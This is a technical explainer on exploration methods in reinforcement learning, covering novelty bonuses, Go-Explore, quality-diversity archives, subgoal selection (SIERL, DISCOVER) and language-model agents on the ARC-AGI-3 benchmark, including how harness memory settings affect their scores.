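The fix works only because walking to a new place in this game changes the screen more than the animations do. A higher threshold also removes the bonus for small changes that matter, such as a menu entry or a missing item. If the distracting change were larger than the useful one, no threshold could exclude the distraction and still reward the useful change. Dharna and colleagues point out that a more abstract description of the screen might remove this distraction, but the agent could then find a new source of endless novelty at that level.

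### Bonuses that outweigh the task

*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) describes a later agent whose novelty bonus counted map positions instead of screens. The agent received 0.005 for each position it had not yet visited in that episode. Animations can't affect this bonus, but computing it requires access to the player's coordinates. The agent also received 2 for each event, such as winning an important battle, and further rewards for healing its team and raising its team's level.

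Pleines and colleagues then removed the position bonus in one experiment and multiplied it by ten in another. The game segment had seven milestones, and they averaged the results over five training runs.

| Bonus per new position | Positions visited | Milestones reached | Beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.005 | 4,275 | 4.19 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 3,284 | 1.04 | 4% |

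One event is worth 400 new positions with the original bonus but only 40 with the larger one. With the larger bonus, the agent avoided even battles and menus to save steps for walking. It still visited fewer positions, probably because it neglected the task, since completing events unlocks new areas and gives the agent 2,048 extra steps each time.

Even the original bonus didn't help when progress required more than walking. No version reached the third gym, which is behind a small tree. To remove the tree, the agent must obtain an item, teach a move to a suitable creature and use the move from a menu. A reward for new map positions doesn't reward most of these steps.

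Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, but novelty bonuses usually don't have the required form. They can make endless exploration more valuable than finishing the task, particularly if they never fade.

### Bonuses that fade too early

Lifelong bonuses can also fade too soon. Suppose an agent has crossed a 50-cell corridor 10,000 times but explored little beyond it. The count bonus is now 0.01 per cell, so crossing the corridor earns 0.5 before weighting. If the agent has also used up the bonuses just past the corridor without learning how to continue, it has little reason to return. With neural networks this can happen quickly, because the predictor may learn to recognise an area before the policy learns to reach it reliably.

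One remedy is an *episodic* bonus, which resets at the start of each episode. The first visit to each of the 50 cells earns a full bonus in every episode, so the agent is rewarded for walking back to the frontier. An episodic bonus also helps when every episode has a new layout, because almost every state would be new under lifelong counts. But the bonus never fades over training, so it can outweigh the task reward indefinitely.

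Never Give Up, an agent that Badia and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines both kinds of bonus. It compares each observation with those from the current episode, and uses random network distillation to measure novelty over all of training. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025), this combination makes the agent adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

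### A bonus needs a memory

An episodic bonus depends on where the agent has already been, which the current observation may not show. *PokeRL* (2026) reports that agents without a record of visited states kept returning to areas they had already explored. Pleines and colleagues gave their agent a small map of visited positions for this reason.

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested how bonuses work with different types of neural memory. In their main task, the agent must find an invisible path across a grid, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. The path stays the same during the episode, so the agent must remember which steps were safe.

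One of their two bonuses, E3B, describes each observation by a feature vector $\phi$ and pays

$$b_t = \phi(o_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\,\phi(o_t)$$

where $C$ starts each episode as $\lambda I$, a small multiple of the identity matrix, and adds $\phi\phi^\top$ for every observation. If each grid cell has its own feature, this equals $1/(N+\lambda)$, where $N$ is the number of earlier visits in that episode. It is then close to a count bonus.

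The table shows success rates, averaged over ten runs, for three of the six network types without and with E3B. GRU is a long-established recurrent network, and RetNet is a newer one with a different memory mechanism.

| Task reward | GRU | RetNet | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for success only | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.16 → 0.56 | 0.06 → 0.00 |
| Also a small penalty for each wrong step | 0.00 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.55 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
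| Also a tiny reward for re-entering known cells | 0.03 → 0.18 | 0.07 → 0.55 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Also a reward for progress along the path | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.01 |

The bonus led agents to explore, but they needed enough memory to use what they found. It helped most when the small penalty made the reward deceptive, because agents without a bonus learned to stop exploring and never succeeded. It hurt when the task's reward already guided the agent along the path. All networks shared the same training settings, so part of the gap between GRU and RetNet may be due to tuning, but varying the bonus weight over a tenfold range did not close the gap.

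A second task reversed the pattern. The agent had to look at an object near the start and remember it at a distant junction. Without a bonus, GRU and RetNet performed no better than guessing, and E3B raised the success rate of each by 0.42. In a third task, the agent received a sequence of symbols on a fixed schedule and had to repeat it backwards. It couldn't affect what it saw, and the bonus made no meaningful difference.

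### Using several bonuses

Different bonuses can lead an agent to different places, so a designer may want to use more than one. But the agent may have trouble learning from their sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* found that some combinations helped more when they included more bonuses, but that too many could make the agent behave worse in fast-changing environments.

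Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, keep the bonuses separate and never add them to the task's reward:

1. Make one copy of the current base policy for each bonus.
2. Train each copy for a few updates, five in the experiments, on its own bonus alone.
3. Measure how much task reward each copy now earns.
4. Calculate how the base policy should change so that the same few updates would lead to copies that earn more, giving the most successful copies the most weight.

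The final policy is the best of the trained copies. The base policy only has to be a good starting point for them.

Cho and Tran tested the method on nine sparse-reward tasks, eight in navigation and one with a robot arm, with ten runs each. It had the best final performance on seven tasks and was similar to the best on the other two. A newer version of random network distillation, which adds its bonus to the task's reward, hardly improved on plain PPO in the three simplest mazes and failed completely with the robot arm. Cho and Tran attribute this to the difficulty of learning from the sum of the bonus and the task's reward, but the two methods also used different bonuses, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

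The method still needs at least one copy to reach the reward, since otherwise there is nothing to pass back to the base policy. Using more bonuses increases the experience it needs. The number of updates also needs tuning. Two updates gave too little exploration, and ten used more experience without improving the final result.

### Setting β and reading the curves

Most agents still use a single sum, and *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers usually fix $\beta$ and tune it by hand, although the best value can vary between tasks and stages of training. A reasonable procedure is:

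1. **Put the bonus on a stable scale.** Burda and colleagues divided it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's total bonuses. They then gave task rewards twice the weight of bonuses. Without this step, the same $\beta$ can mean very different things in two games.
2. **Compare totals over an episode.** Suppose success earns 1 and ends the episode, while an agent that keeps wandering can earn an average bonus of 0.2 per step for 500 steps. Wandering is then worth up to $100\beta$, so $\beta$ should be below 0.01.
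3. **Try values at least ten times smaller and larger, and also zero.** The run without a bonus is important because a bonus can reduce performance when the task's reward is already informative.
4. **Reduce β once the agent succeeds regularly.** *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a weight that decays over time, and argues that bonuses should fade by themselves once the agent understands the local dynamics. If success then becomes less frequent, the decay was too early.

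The total reward is a poor measure of progress because it includes the novelty bonus, which the agent can collect without getting better at the task. The designer should plot the task's reward, the bonus and state coverage separately, and record where the agent earns its bonuses.

| Task reward | Bonus | State coverage | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | High and steady | Flat | Unpredictable or endlessly varied observations | Other features, a higher novelty threshold or learning progress |
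| Flat | Near zero | Flat | The bonus faded before the agent got past the frontier | An episodic bonus or an archive |
| Falling | High | High or rising | The bonus outweighs the task | A smaller β |
| Flat | Falling | Rising | The bonus ignores a necessary step, or the agent forgets what it found | A bonus for that kind of step, or better memory |
| Rising | Falling | Rising, then level | None | A gradual reduction in β |

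## Remembering promising states and returning to them

A novelty bonus can lead an agent to the edge of the area it knows, but the agent may later forget how to get back there. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) suspect in *Go-Explore* that this is a major reason bonuses do poorly on the hardest games. Their algorithm, also called Go-Explore, stores the states it has reached in an archive, returns to one of them, and only then starts to explore.

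### Detachment and derailment

*Detachment* means that an agent stops visiting a promising area before it has fully explored it. Suppose an agent starts each episode between two mazes, and its novelty bonus leads it halfway through the western one. A few random actions then take it into the eastern maze, where everything is new, so it explores that maze completely. Half of the western maze is still unexplored, but the agent has used up the bonuses on the way there, and its neural network may have forgotten the route. Slowly restoring the bonuses doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can detach again.

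*Derailment* happens when an agent tries to return to a promising state but its own exploratory actions take it off the route. Suppose the route takes 100 exact moves and any random action ruins the attempt. Under ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with probability ε at each step, the agent arrives in only 0.6% of its attempts when ε = 0.05. With ε = 0.01 it arrives in 37%, but then takes only about one random action in its next 100 moves, so it hardly explores. The agent needs little randomness on the way and a lot after it arrives, but ε-greedy exploration adds the same amount throughout.

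Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, looked for derailment in a simulated robot arm that got a reward only for putting an object on a shelf. In all 20 runs with a count bonus, the agent touched the object and at some point gripped it from both sides. But in 18 of them, the count for gripping was at most a tenth of the count for touching, even though the rarely visited gripping states often carried some of the highest bonuses. This fits derailment, but it could also mean that the policy was slow to learn a precise grasp.

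### How Go-Explore works

The version of Go-Explore for Atari games proceeds as follows:

1. Group similar states into *cells*, and start an archive that contains only the initial cell.
2. Choose a cell from the archive with probability proportional to $W = 1/\sqrt{C+1}$, where $C$ is the number of exploration rounds that have visited the cell.
3. Return to the cell by loading a saved state of the simulator.
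4. Take up to 100 random actions. Each one repeats the previous action with probability 95%, so the agent holds an action for about 20 steps on average.
5. Add every new cell to the archive, along with the simulator state and the actions that led there. If the agent reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, replace the old entry.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then train a policy on the best action sequences.

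The last step is necessary because a stored sequence of actions works only if the game responds exactly the same way each time. Go-Explore uses the *backward algorithm*, which places the agent near the end of a stored sequence and trains it until it scores at least as well as the sequence did from there. The algorithm then moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats until the agent can play from the beginning. During this training the game randomly repeats some actions, so the policy has to learn to recover from small disturbances.

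The choice of cells matters a lot. If every screen image had its own cell, the archive would fill up with near-copies. If all images shared one cell, the agent would never find anything new. The simplest version of Go-Explore shrinks each image to a few grey pixels and treats images that then look identical as one cell. The 2019 version used a fixed size of 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades. The later version keeps adjusting the size and the number of shades to maximise

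$$\frac{H}{\sqrt{|n/T - 1| + 1}}$$

on a sample of recent images. Here $n$ is the number of cells the sample falls into, and $T$ is a target number. $H$ measures how evenly the images are spread over the cells, and is 1 if they are spread perfectly evenly. With a target of 100, an even spread over 100 cells scores 1, while an even spread over 400 cells scores only 0.5.

### One round in the two-row maze

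In the two-row maze from the first section, each square can be a cell. Call the squares of the bottom row B1 to B6 and those of the top row T1 to T6. The agent starts at B3, the exit is B6, and a wall separates B5 from B6. Suppose each round has three random moves and the archive looks like this:

| Cell | B5 | B4 | B3 | B2 | B1 | T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds that visited it | 8 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 3 |
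| Weight $W$ | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Chance of selection | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 17% | 26% |

Suppose the algorithm picks T1, the most likely choice. It loads the saved state, and the agent moves east, east and west, visiting T2, T3 and then T2 again. Both cells are new, so the archive stores T2 with a route of four moves from the start and T3 with a route of five. The second visit to T2 took six moves, so it doesn't replace the shorter route. The agent can now start a round four moves from the exit, even if an earlier round ends back at B3.

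The algorithm could instead have picked B5, a dead end, because it gives every cell some chance of selection. But a rule that always returned to the newest cell could do much worse. If B5 were the newest cell and each round had only one move, the agent would step back to B4 every time and never find anything new.

The archive makes a much larger difference in Deep Sea. Suppose the algorithm picks uniformly among all cells it has reached and makes one random move per round. For $N = 20$, it never has more than 210 cells to choose from, so it picks the furthest cell on the diagonal at least once every 210 rounds on average. The random move from that cell goes right half the time, so each of the 20 steps takes at most 420 rounds on average. The whole route takes at most 8,400 rounds on average, compared with about a million episodes of random play.

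### Results on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

The table shows average scores for the policies that Ecoffet and colleagues trained on the two games. All of them were tested with random repeats of their actions. "Hand-made cells" are based on features the designers chose: the character's room and position, and for Montezuma's Revenge also the level and the keys.

| Agent | Resets | Hand-made cells | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
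|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| Best earlier agent | – | – | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore | Yes | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore with a learned return policy | No | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |

With resets and hand-made cells, the agent beat the human world record of 1.2 million points on Montezuma's Revenge. A time limit on episodes kept the score from going higher. On Pitfall, the agent came close to the maximum of 112,000 points. Pitfall is harder to explore because it has only 32 positive rewards in 255 rooms and many actions carry small penalties, so earlier agents often learned to stand still.

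The version of Go-Explore without hand-made cells matched or beat the best earlier agent, and beat the average human, on all 11 difficult games that Ecoffet and colleagues chose. This took a lot of computation. Each final policy learned from ten exploration runs of two billion frames, and training it usually took another ten billion.

### Do resets and hand-made cells do the work?

In *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026) object that Go-Explore depends heavily on domain-specific heuristics. Another objection is that a robot in the real world can't reset by loading a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether to allow such resets.

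Even without hand-made cells, Go-Explore scored nearly four times as much as the best earlier agent on Montezuma's Revenge, so they are clearly not essential. Adding them raised its score about 40-fold on that game and 15-fold on Pitfall. Part of the gain on Montezuma's Revenge may come from a hand-made selection rule, which favoured cells where the agent held more keys and divided a cell's weight by ten for each level it lay below the highest one reached.

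Good cells don't guarantee success either. In the robot-arm task, the agent with the count bonus used the same hand-made cells as Go-Explore and never earned a reward in two billion frames. Go-Explore found a successful sequence for each of four shelves within 20 million frames, and 198 of its 200 training runs then produced a reliable policy. The count-bonus agent had neither an archive nor resets, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

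To test Go-Explore without resets, Ecoffet and colleagues trained a *goal-conditioned policy*, which receives the current state and a target cell and learns to reach the target. Distant targets were too difficult at first, so the agent follows the stored route one cell at a time. It earns a reward of 1 for each cell along the way and 3 for the last. It may skip ahead by up to nine cells, so it doesn't have to copy detours. If it takes too long to reach the next cell, its actions become more random until it makes progress.

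After returning to a cell, the agent explores with random actions half the time. Otherwise it uses the policy to head for a neighbouring cell or another cell in the archive. Exploring with the policy found about four times as many new cells as random actions did, because a policy that has learned to cross one kind of obstacle can reuse that skill elsewhere.

The learned policy is good evidence that Go-Explore can work without resets, because it scored eight times as high as the best earlier agent on Montezuma's Revenge. But its score was only one-eighteenth of the score with resets on that game, and one-fifth on Pitfall. Ecoffet and colleagues tested this version only with hand-made cells, so the results don't show how well an archive works when the agent has neither resets nor hand-made cells.

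Agent57, published at about the same time, explores with novelty bonuses. It scored 18,756 on Pitfall, compared with 6,954 for Go-Explore with resets but no hand-made cells. On Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57 scored 9,352 and the same version of Go-Explore scored 43,791. Go-Explore did better on seven of the 11 games. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, over three times as many as Go-Explore used on most games, and played an easier version of the games without random action repeats. Even so, its Pitfall score suggests that an agent can explore that game well without an archive of saved states.

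Resets can also lead an agent to a solution that works only by luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a safe overpass some distance away. Suppose the highway has five lanes and a random dash across each lane succeeds one time in ten. If the robot can restart from a saved state after each lane, it needs about 50 dashes to get across. The direct route then replaces the overpass route in the archive because it is shorter. But without the saved states, the robot would get across this way only once in 100,000 attempts, and there may be no policy that reliably takes the direct route.

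A robot that has to walk back to each lane would probably never get across this way and would more likely learn to use the overpass. It could also record how often it manages to return to each cell and avoid replacing a reliable route with an unreliable one. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest this safeguard but did not need it for the two games.

### Novelty search and quality-diversity archives

While exploring, Go-Explore makes little use of the task's reward. It mostly picks cells by how rarely it has visited them, and uses the score only to choose between two routes to the same cell. Lehman and Stanley had already argued in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that a search can do better by ignoring the objective altogether. Their method, *novelty search*, evolves a population of policies. It keeps the ones whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier policies and randomly changes them to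 produce the next generation.

They tested it with simulated robots in a deceptive maze. The two-row maze shows why novelty can help in such mazes. We can describe each policy's behaviour by the square where its episode ends, and define its novelty as the average distance from that square to the two nearest endpoints in the archive. Suppose the archive contains the endpoints of three earlier policies, B4, B5 and B5. Selection by distance to the exit would favour another policy that ends at B5, because it is one square away, but its novelty is 0. Selection by distance would discard a policy that ends at T1, about five squares from the exit in a straight line. Novelty search keeps this policy because its novelty is 3.6, and a small change to it may take it further along the top row.

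This works because the maze has only 12 possible endpoints. Once policies have ended at most of them, reaching the exit is one of the few new behaviours left. If the maze had no outer wall, policies could keep stopping in new places without getting closer to the exit. A more detailed description of behaviour causes a similar problem. With ten possible values for each feature, two features allow 100 different behaviours and six features allow a million. Nearly all of them may be useless for the task, and novelty search does not favour the useful ones.

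*Quality-diversity* algorithms restore the objective but use it only to compare solutions that behave similarly. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, divides the space of behaviours into cells and keeps the best-scoring solution in each. It repeatedly picks a stored solution, changes it slightly and runs the result. The new solution enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the solution already there. In the two-row maze, a policy that ends at T1 can therefore be replaced only by a better-scoring policy that also ends at T1, not by one that stands at the wall.

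Go-Explore updates its archive much as MAP-Elites does, but it stores places the agent has reached, while MAP-Elites usually stores styles of behaviour. Go-Explore also extends a stored route from its end instead of changing a policy and running it again from the start. Both methods have to fill a very large number of cells if the space they divide has many dimensions.

### SIERL: choosing subgoals on the frontier

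An agent can save effort by choosing more carefully where to return. Sotirchos and colleagues base this choice on a rule from planning. Their method, SIERL, keeps a *frontier* of states and actions that works like the open list in best-first search. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a subgoal from the frontier and uses a goal-conditioned policy to reach it. It then heads for the main goal, and it can make this switch early if it comes across a state it has never seen.

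The frontier leaves out states that the agent already knows how to reach. SIERL measures this by the *familiarity* of the route,

$$F(s_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{N(s_i)}{N(s_i)+1}$$

where $N(s_i)$ is the number of visits to the $i$-th state on the way to $s_k$. If the agent has visited each of the ten states on a route 99 times, the familiarity is 0.90. For a route of 30 such states it is 0.74. Distant states therefore need more practice before they leave the frontier. SIERL also leaves out the least-visited tenth of the candidates, since the agent may have reached them by a fluke.

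It then gives each remaining candidate a cost:

$$c_n^{\,w_n}\,(w_c\, c_c + w_g\, c_g)$$

Here $c_c$ is the estimated cost of getting from the start to the candidate, and $c_g$ is the estimated cost of getting from the candidate to the main goal. The agent gets both from its value estimates. It is more likely to choose candidates with a lower overall cost. The factor $c_n$ is larger for candidates the agent has rarely tried, so the agent tends to practise subgoals it has already begun to learn. In the experiments, $w_c$ was 1 and $w_g$ was 0.5. Ignoring SIERL's rescaling, a candidate six moves from the start and ten from the goal has a cost of 11, while an equally familiar one eight moves from the start and four from the goal has a cost of 10, so the agent would be slightly more likely to choose the second.

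Sotirchos and colleagues tested SIERL in small grid worlds, with ten runs per method. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning, a count bonus, training on random goals, and *hindsight experience replay*, which learns from failures by treating the state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. In corridors lined with one-way tiles that require an exact sequence of moves, SIERL learned to reach the main goal in all ten runs. It did about as well as the count bonus in the shorter corridors and better in the longest one.

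In a grid with four rooms, however, the agent with the count bonus was better at reaching the main goal. SIERL's clearest advantage was that it also learned to reach other places. It beat every baseline when tested on random goals in the four rooms and in a grid with a concave trap. In a larger grid with nine rooms, the agent with the count bonus soon kept to the shortest path from start to goal, while SIERL continued to expand the area it visited.

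These experiments provide only weak evidence for the selection rule. Choosing subgoals at random from the frontier clearly hurt performance on the main goal in the four rooms. But changing the weights of the two path costs made almost no difference in the one corridor where Sotirchos and colleagues varied them. They also imitated an older method, MEGA, by ignoring the path costs and choosing the states the agent had reached least often, and this performed about as well as SIERL on a nine-room task with locked doors. The agent may not need guidance toward the goal in a small grid, because it can explore all of it. SIERL also relies on visit counts, so in its current form it works only with discrete states and actions.

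### DISCOVER: choosing subgoals relevant to the target

Direction matters more when the agent can't cover the whole space. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, choose among the states the agent has already reached by maximising

$$\alpha\,[V(s_0,g) + \beta\,\sigma(s_0,g)] + (1-\alpha)\,[V(g,g^\star) + \beta\,\sigma(g,g^\star)]$$

where $s_0$ is the start, $g$ the candidate subgoal and $g^\star$ the target. $V(x,y)$ is minus the estimated number of steps from $x$ to $y$. The agent trains several value networks, and $\sigma$ measures how much they disagree. The first bracket favours subgoals that the agent can probably reach but hasn't mastered. The second favours subgoals that seem close to the target, or whose distance from it is still uncertain.

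In the two-row maze, suppose the agent has reached B5 and T1, its estimates are accurate and $\alpha$ is 0.1. B5 is two moves from the start and 11 from the exit, so it scores $0.1 \times (-2) + 0.9 \times (-11) = -10.1$. T1 is three moves from the start and six from the exit, so it scores −5.7, and the agent returns there. But if the agent hasn't yet learned about the wall and estimates distances in a straight line, B5 scores −1.1 and T1 about −4.9, so it returns to B5, the dead end. The uncertainty term is meant to keep the agent from relying too much on such early estimates.

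DISCOVER sets $\beta$ to 1 and adjusts $\alpha$ during training so that the agent reaches about half of its subgoals. If the agent fails too often, $\alpha$ rises and the agent chooses easier subgoals. After reaching a subgoal, the agent takes random actions until the episode ends, much as in Go-Explore. It has no access to resets, and it learns all its distance estimates from its own experience, using hindsight experience replay.

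Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DISCOVER with four other ways of choosing goals: always choosing the target, choosing uniformly among the states reached, choosing the rarest state as MEGA does, and using their own formula without the second bracket. The tasks were a four-legged robot in a maze, a robot arm that moves a cube, and random mazes with two to six dimensions. Over ten runs per method, DISCOVER learned faster than the others, especially on the harder versions of the tasks.

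The methods differed most clearly in the random mazes. Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured how many steps each method needed to reach the target in 10% of its attempts, with a limit of 50 million steps. The methods that ignore the target eventually succeeded in two dimensions but consistently failed in more than three, while DISCOVER succeeded in up to six. The number of cells to cover grows rapidly with the number of dimensions, which also weakens novelty search. A space ten cells wide in each direction has 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six, but a direct route to the target may still be only a few dozen cells long.

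They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of episodes before the target comes within reach is at most proportional to

$$\frac{D\,d^2}{\kappa^3}$$

up to logarithmic factors and for a fixed $\alpha$. $D$ is the distance from the start to the target, $d$ is the number of features that describe the values, and $\kappa$ is the rate at which the set of reachable goals expands. Doubling the distance doubles the bound, and halving the rate of expansion makes it eight times larger. The size of the whole space doesn't appear.

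This result's strongest assumption is that each attempt to reach a subgoal also gives the agent some information about how far that subgoal is from the target. In practice, the value networks have to estimate this distance by generalising from familiar states, and a network that generalises badly could send the agent in the wrong direction for a long time. Training several value networks also takes extra computation, which could be a serious drawback for large models.

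DISCOVER also requires a known target. A designer can give a robot the coordinates where the cube should go, but an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge doesn't know where the next reward is. The second bracket has no target to measure against there, so choosing rarely visited cells from an archive is a more natural starting point.

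## Language-model agents: exploring a new environment and learning from rare success

A language model starts with a lot of knowledge about websites, programs and games, which works as a heuristic for what to try first. This knowledge helps less in an environment unlike anything in the training data. There, an agent has to explore while acting, to find out how the environment works, and keep what it learns in its notes. It also has to explore during training, where it must succeed at least sometimes by chance, because only successes can improve its weights.

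### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games that tests the first kind of exploration. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 25 of them public. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, and the only feedback is that it has finished a level. The reward is therefore sparse, and flat almost everywhere, as the first section defines those terms.

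The foundation tried the format in 2025 with six preview games. Three of them use only clicks, which gives the agent 4,096 possible actions at every step. If a button covers nine cells, a random click hits it about once in 455 tries.

### A graph explorer that learns nothing

Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, built an agent for these preview games without any training or language model. It treats each level as a graph, with screens as nodes and actions as the links between them:

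1. **Segment the frame.** Divide the screen into connected areas of one colour. In click games, each area counts as one action.
2. **Hide the status bar.** Mask the part of the screen that probably shows the remaining steps, then turn the rest into a short code that identifies the state.
3. **Rank the actions.** Sort the areas into five tiers by size, shape and colour, with the likeliest buttons first and the probable status bar last.
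4. **Test something new here.** If the current state has untested actions in the top tier, pick one at random and record where it leads.
5. **Otherwise go to the nearest untested action.** Follow known links to the closest state that still has an untested action in that tier.
6. **Add the next tier** only when no such state is reachable.

With 20 areas on the screen, the first step reduces 4,096 actions to 20. Masking the step counter matters because it would otherwise make every screen look new, much as the animated water did for the Pokémon agent. The graph serves the same purpose as Go-Explore's archive, but the agent has to return to a promising state by taking actions instead of loading it.

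In a full eight-hour run, which allows up to 96,000 actions per game, this agent solved a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels, 16 of them in the three private games. With a limit of 4,000 actions, it solved 10 private levels, compared with 6 for random play and 5 for an agent in which the language model GPT-4.1 wrote programs to play the games. The language-model result comes from a single official run with a model from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

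Segmentation accounts for much of the gain. Random play with segmented frames solved five levels of one public click game and two of another within 4,000 actions, and the complete agent solved no more levels in either game. The graph helped more in one private game, where the agent solved four levels when it only preferred untested actions in its current state and seven when it could also navigate to untested actions in other states.

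The method depends on the games being deterministic and fully visible, and it has to test nearly every action in every state. A level with 1,000 states and 20 actions in each has 20,000 combinations, which fits into the budget, but one with 10,000 states has 200,000. Rudakov and colleagues found that performance fell in later levels of two games for this reason. Because of a small bug, the version they submitted to the official contest also didn't record that it had tested actions that reset the level, so it sometimes chose the same reset repeatedly and solved 12 private levels instead of 16.

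### Levels solved and actions used

The contest ranking depends on the measure used. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists both the number of private levels each agent solved and a score for how few actions it needed compared with humans.

| Agent | Levels solved | Actions | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Graph explorer | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
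| GPT-4.1 writing programs | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

StochasticGoose, the winner, trained a small neural network during play to predict which actions would change the screen. In one public game, it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned what it could click on. The graph explorer solved more than twice as many levels as the language-model agent, but it used about 23,000 actions per solved level, while the language-model agent used 2,400.

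The full benchmark, released in March 2026, counts only efficiency. If an agent completes a level in $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The baseline for each level is the number of actions taken by the upper-median player among those who completed it. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that finishes only the first three levels, each with twice the baseline number of actions, scores 10% for the game.

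The official test also stops an agent on a level once it has used five times as many actions as a person typically needs. The graph explorer could barely begin its search within that limit, so its score of 30 out of 52 preview levels cannot be compared with percentage scores on the full benchmark.

### From under 1% to 62.7%

The official scores use 55 semi-private games, which outside developers cannot see, and the same *harness* for every model. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives the model no tools and carries forward only the notes that the model writes.

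| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At release in March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Between March and July | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

No frontier model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at release. GPT-5.5 also scored below 1%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The large gains came within about two months in the summer. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

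ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a more specific explanation for Astra, which recorded each game as a compact set of symbols for objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. Good notes are especially valuable in the Standard harness, where they are the only record of the model's earlier thinking. But this explanation comes from reading replays, and nobody has tested how Astra would score with worse notes.

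ARC Prize also ran Astra with a *Provider Adapter* harness, which uses the memory features OpenAI designed for its models. The harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarises long conversations so the model can continue from its earlier work. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness. At maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

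The table below shows scores for both harnesses at five of the six settings for how long the model may reason.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made a larger difference than reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness. An agent that keeps no record of why it tried an action has to work out the game again at every step, so it wastes part of its exploration.

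OpenAI had noticed the same effect with an earlier model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Because they changed both settings at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also has an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

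These results rule out several tempting comparisons:

- **Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%** come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set them side by side. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%.
- **Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2%** differ in both the harness and the games. The public games are easier than the semi-private ones.
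- **Scores from harnesses built for these games** may not carry over to others. With one such harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0.0% on another.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as the developer reports them along with the cost. That rule is sensible for judging a product, but the Standard harness is a stricter test of how well the model itself explores, because the model must select what to remember.

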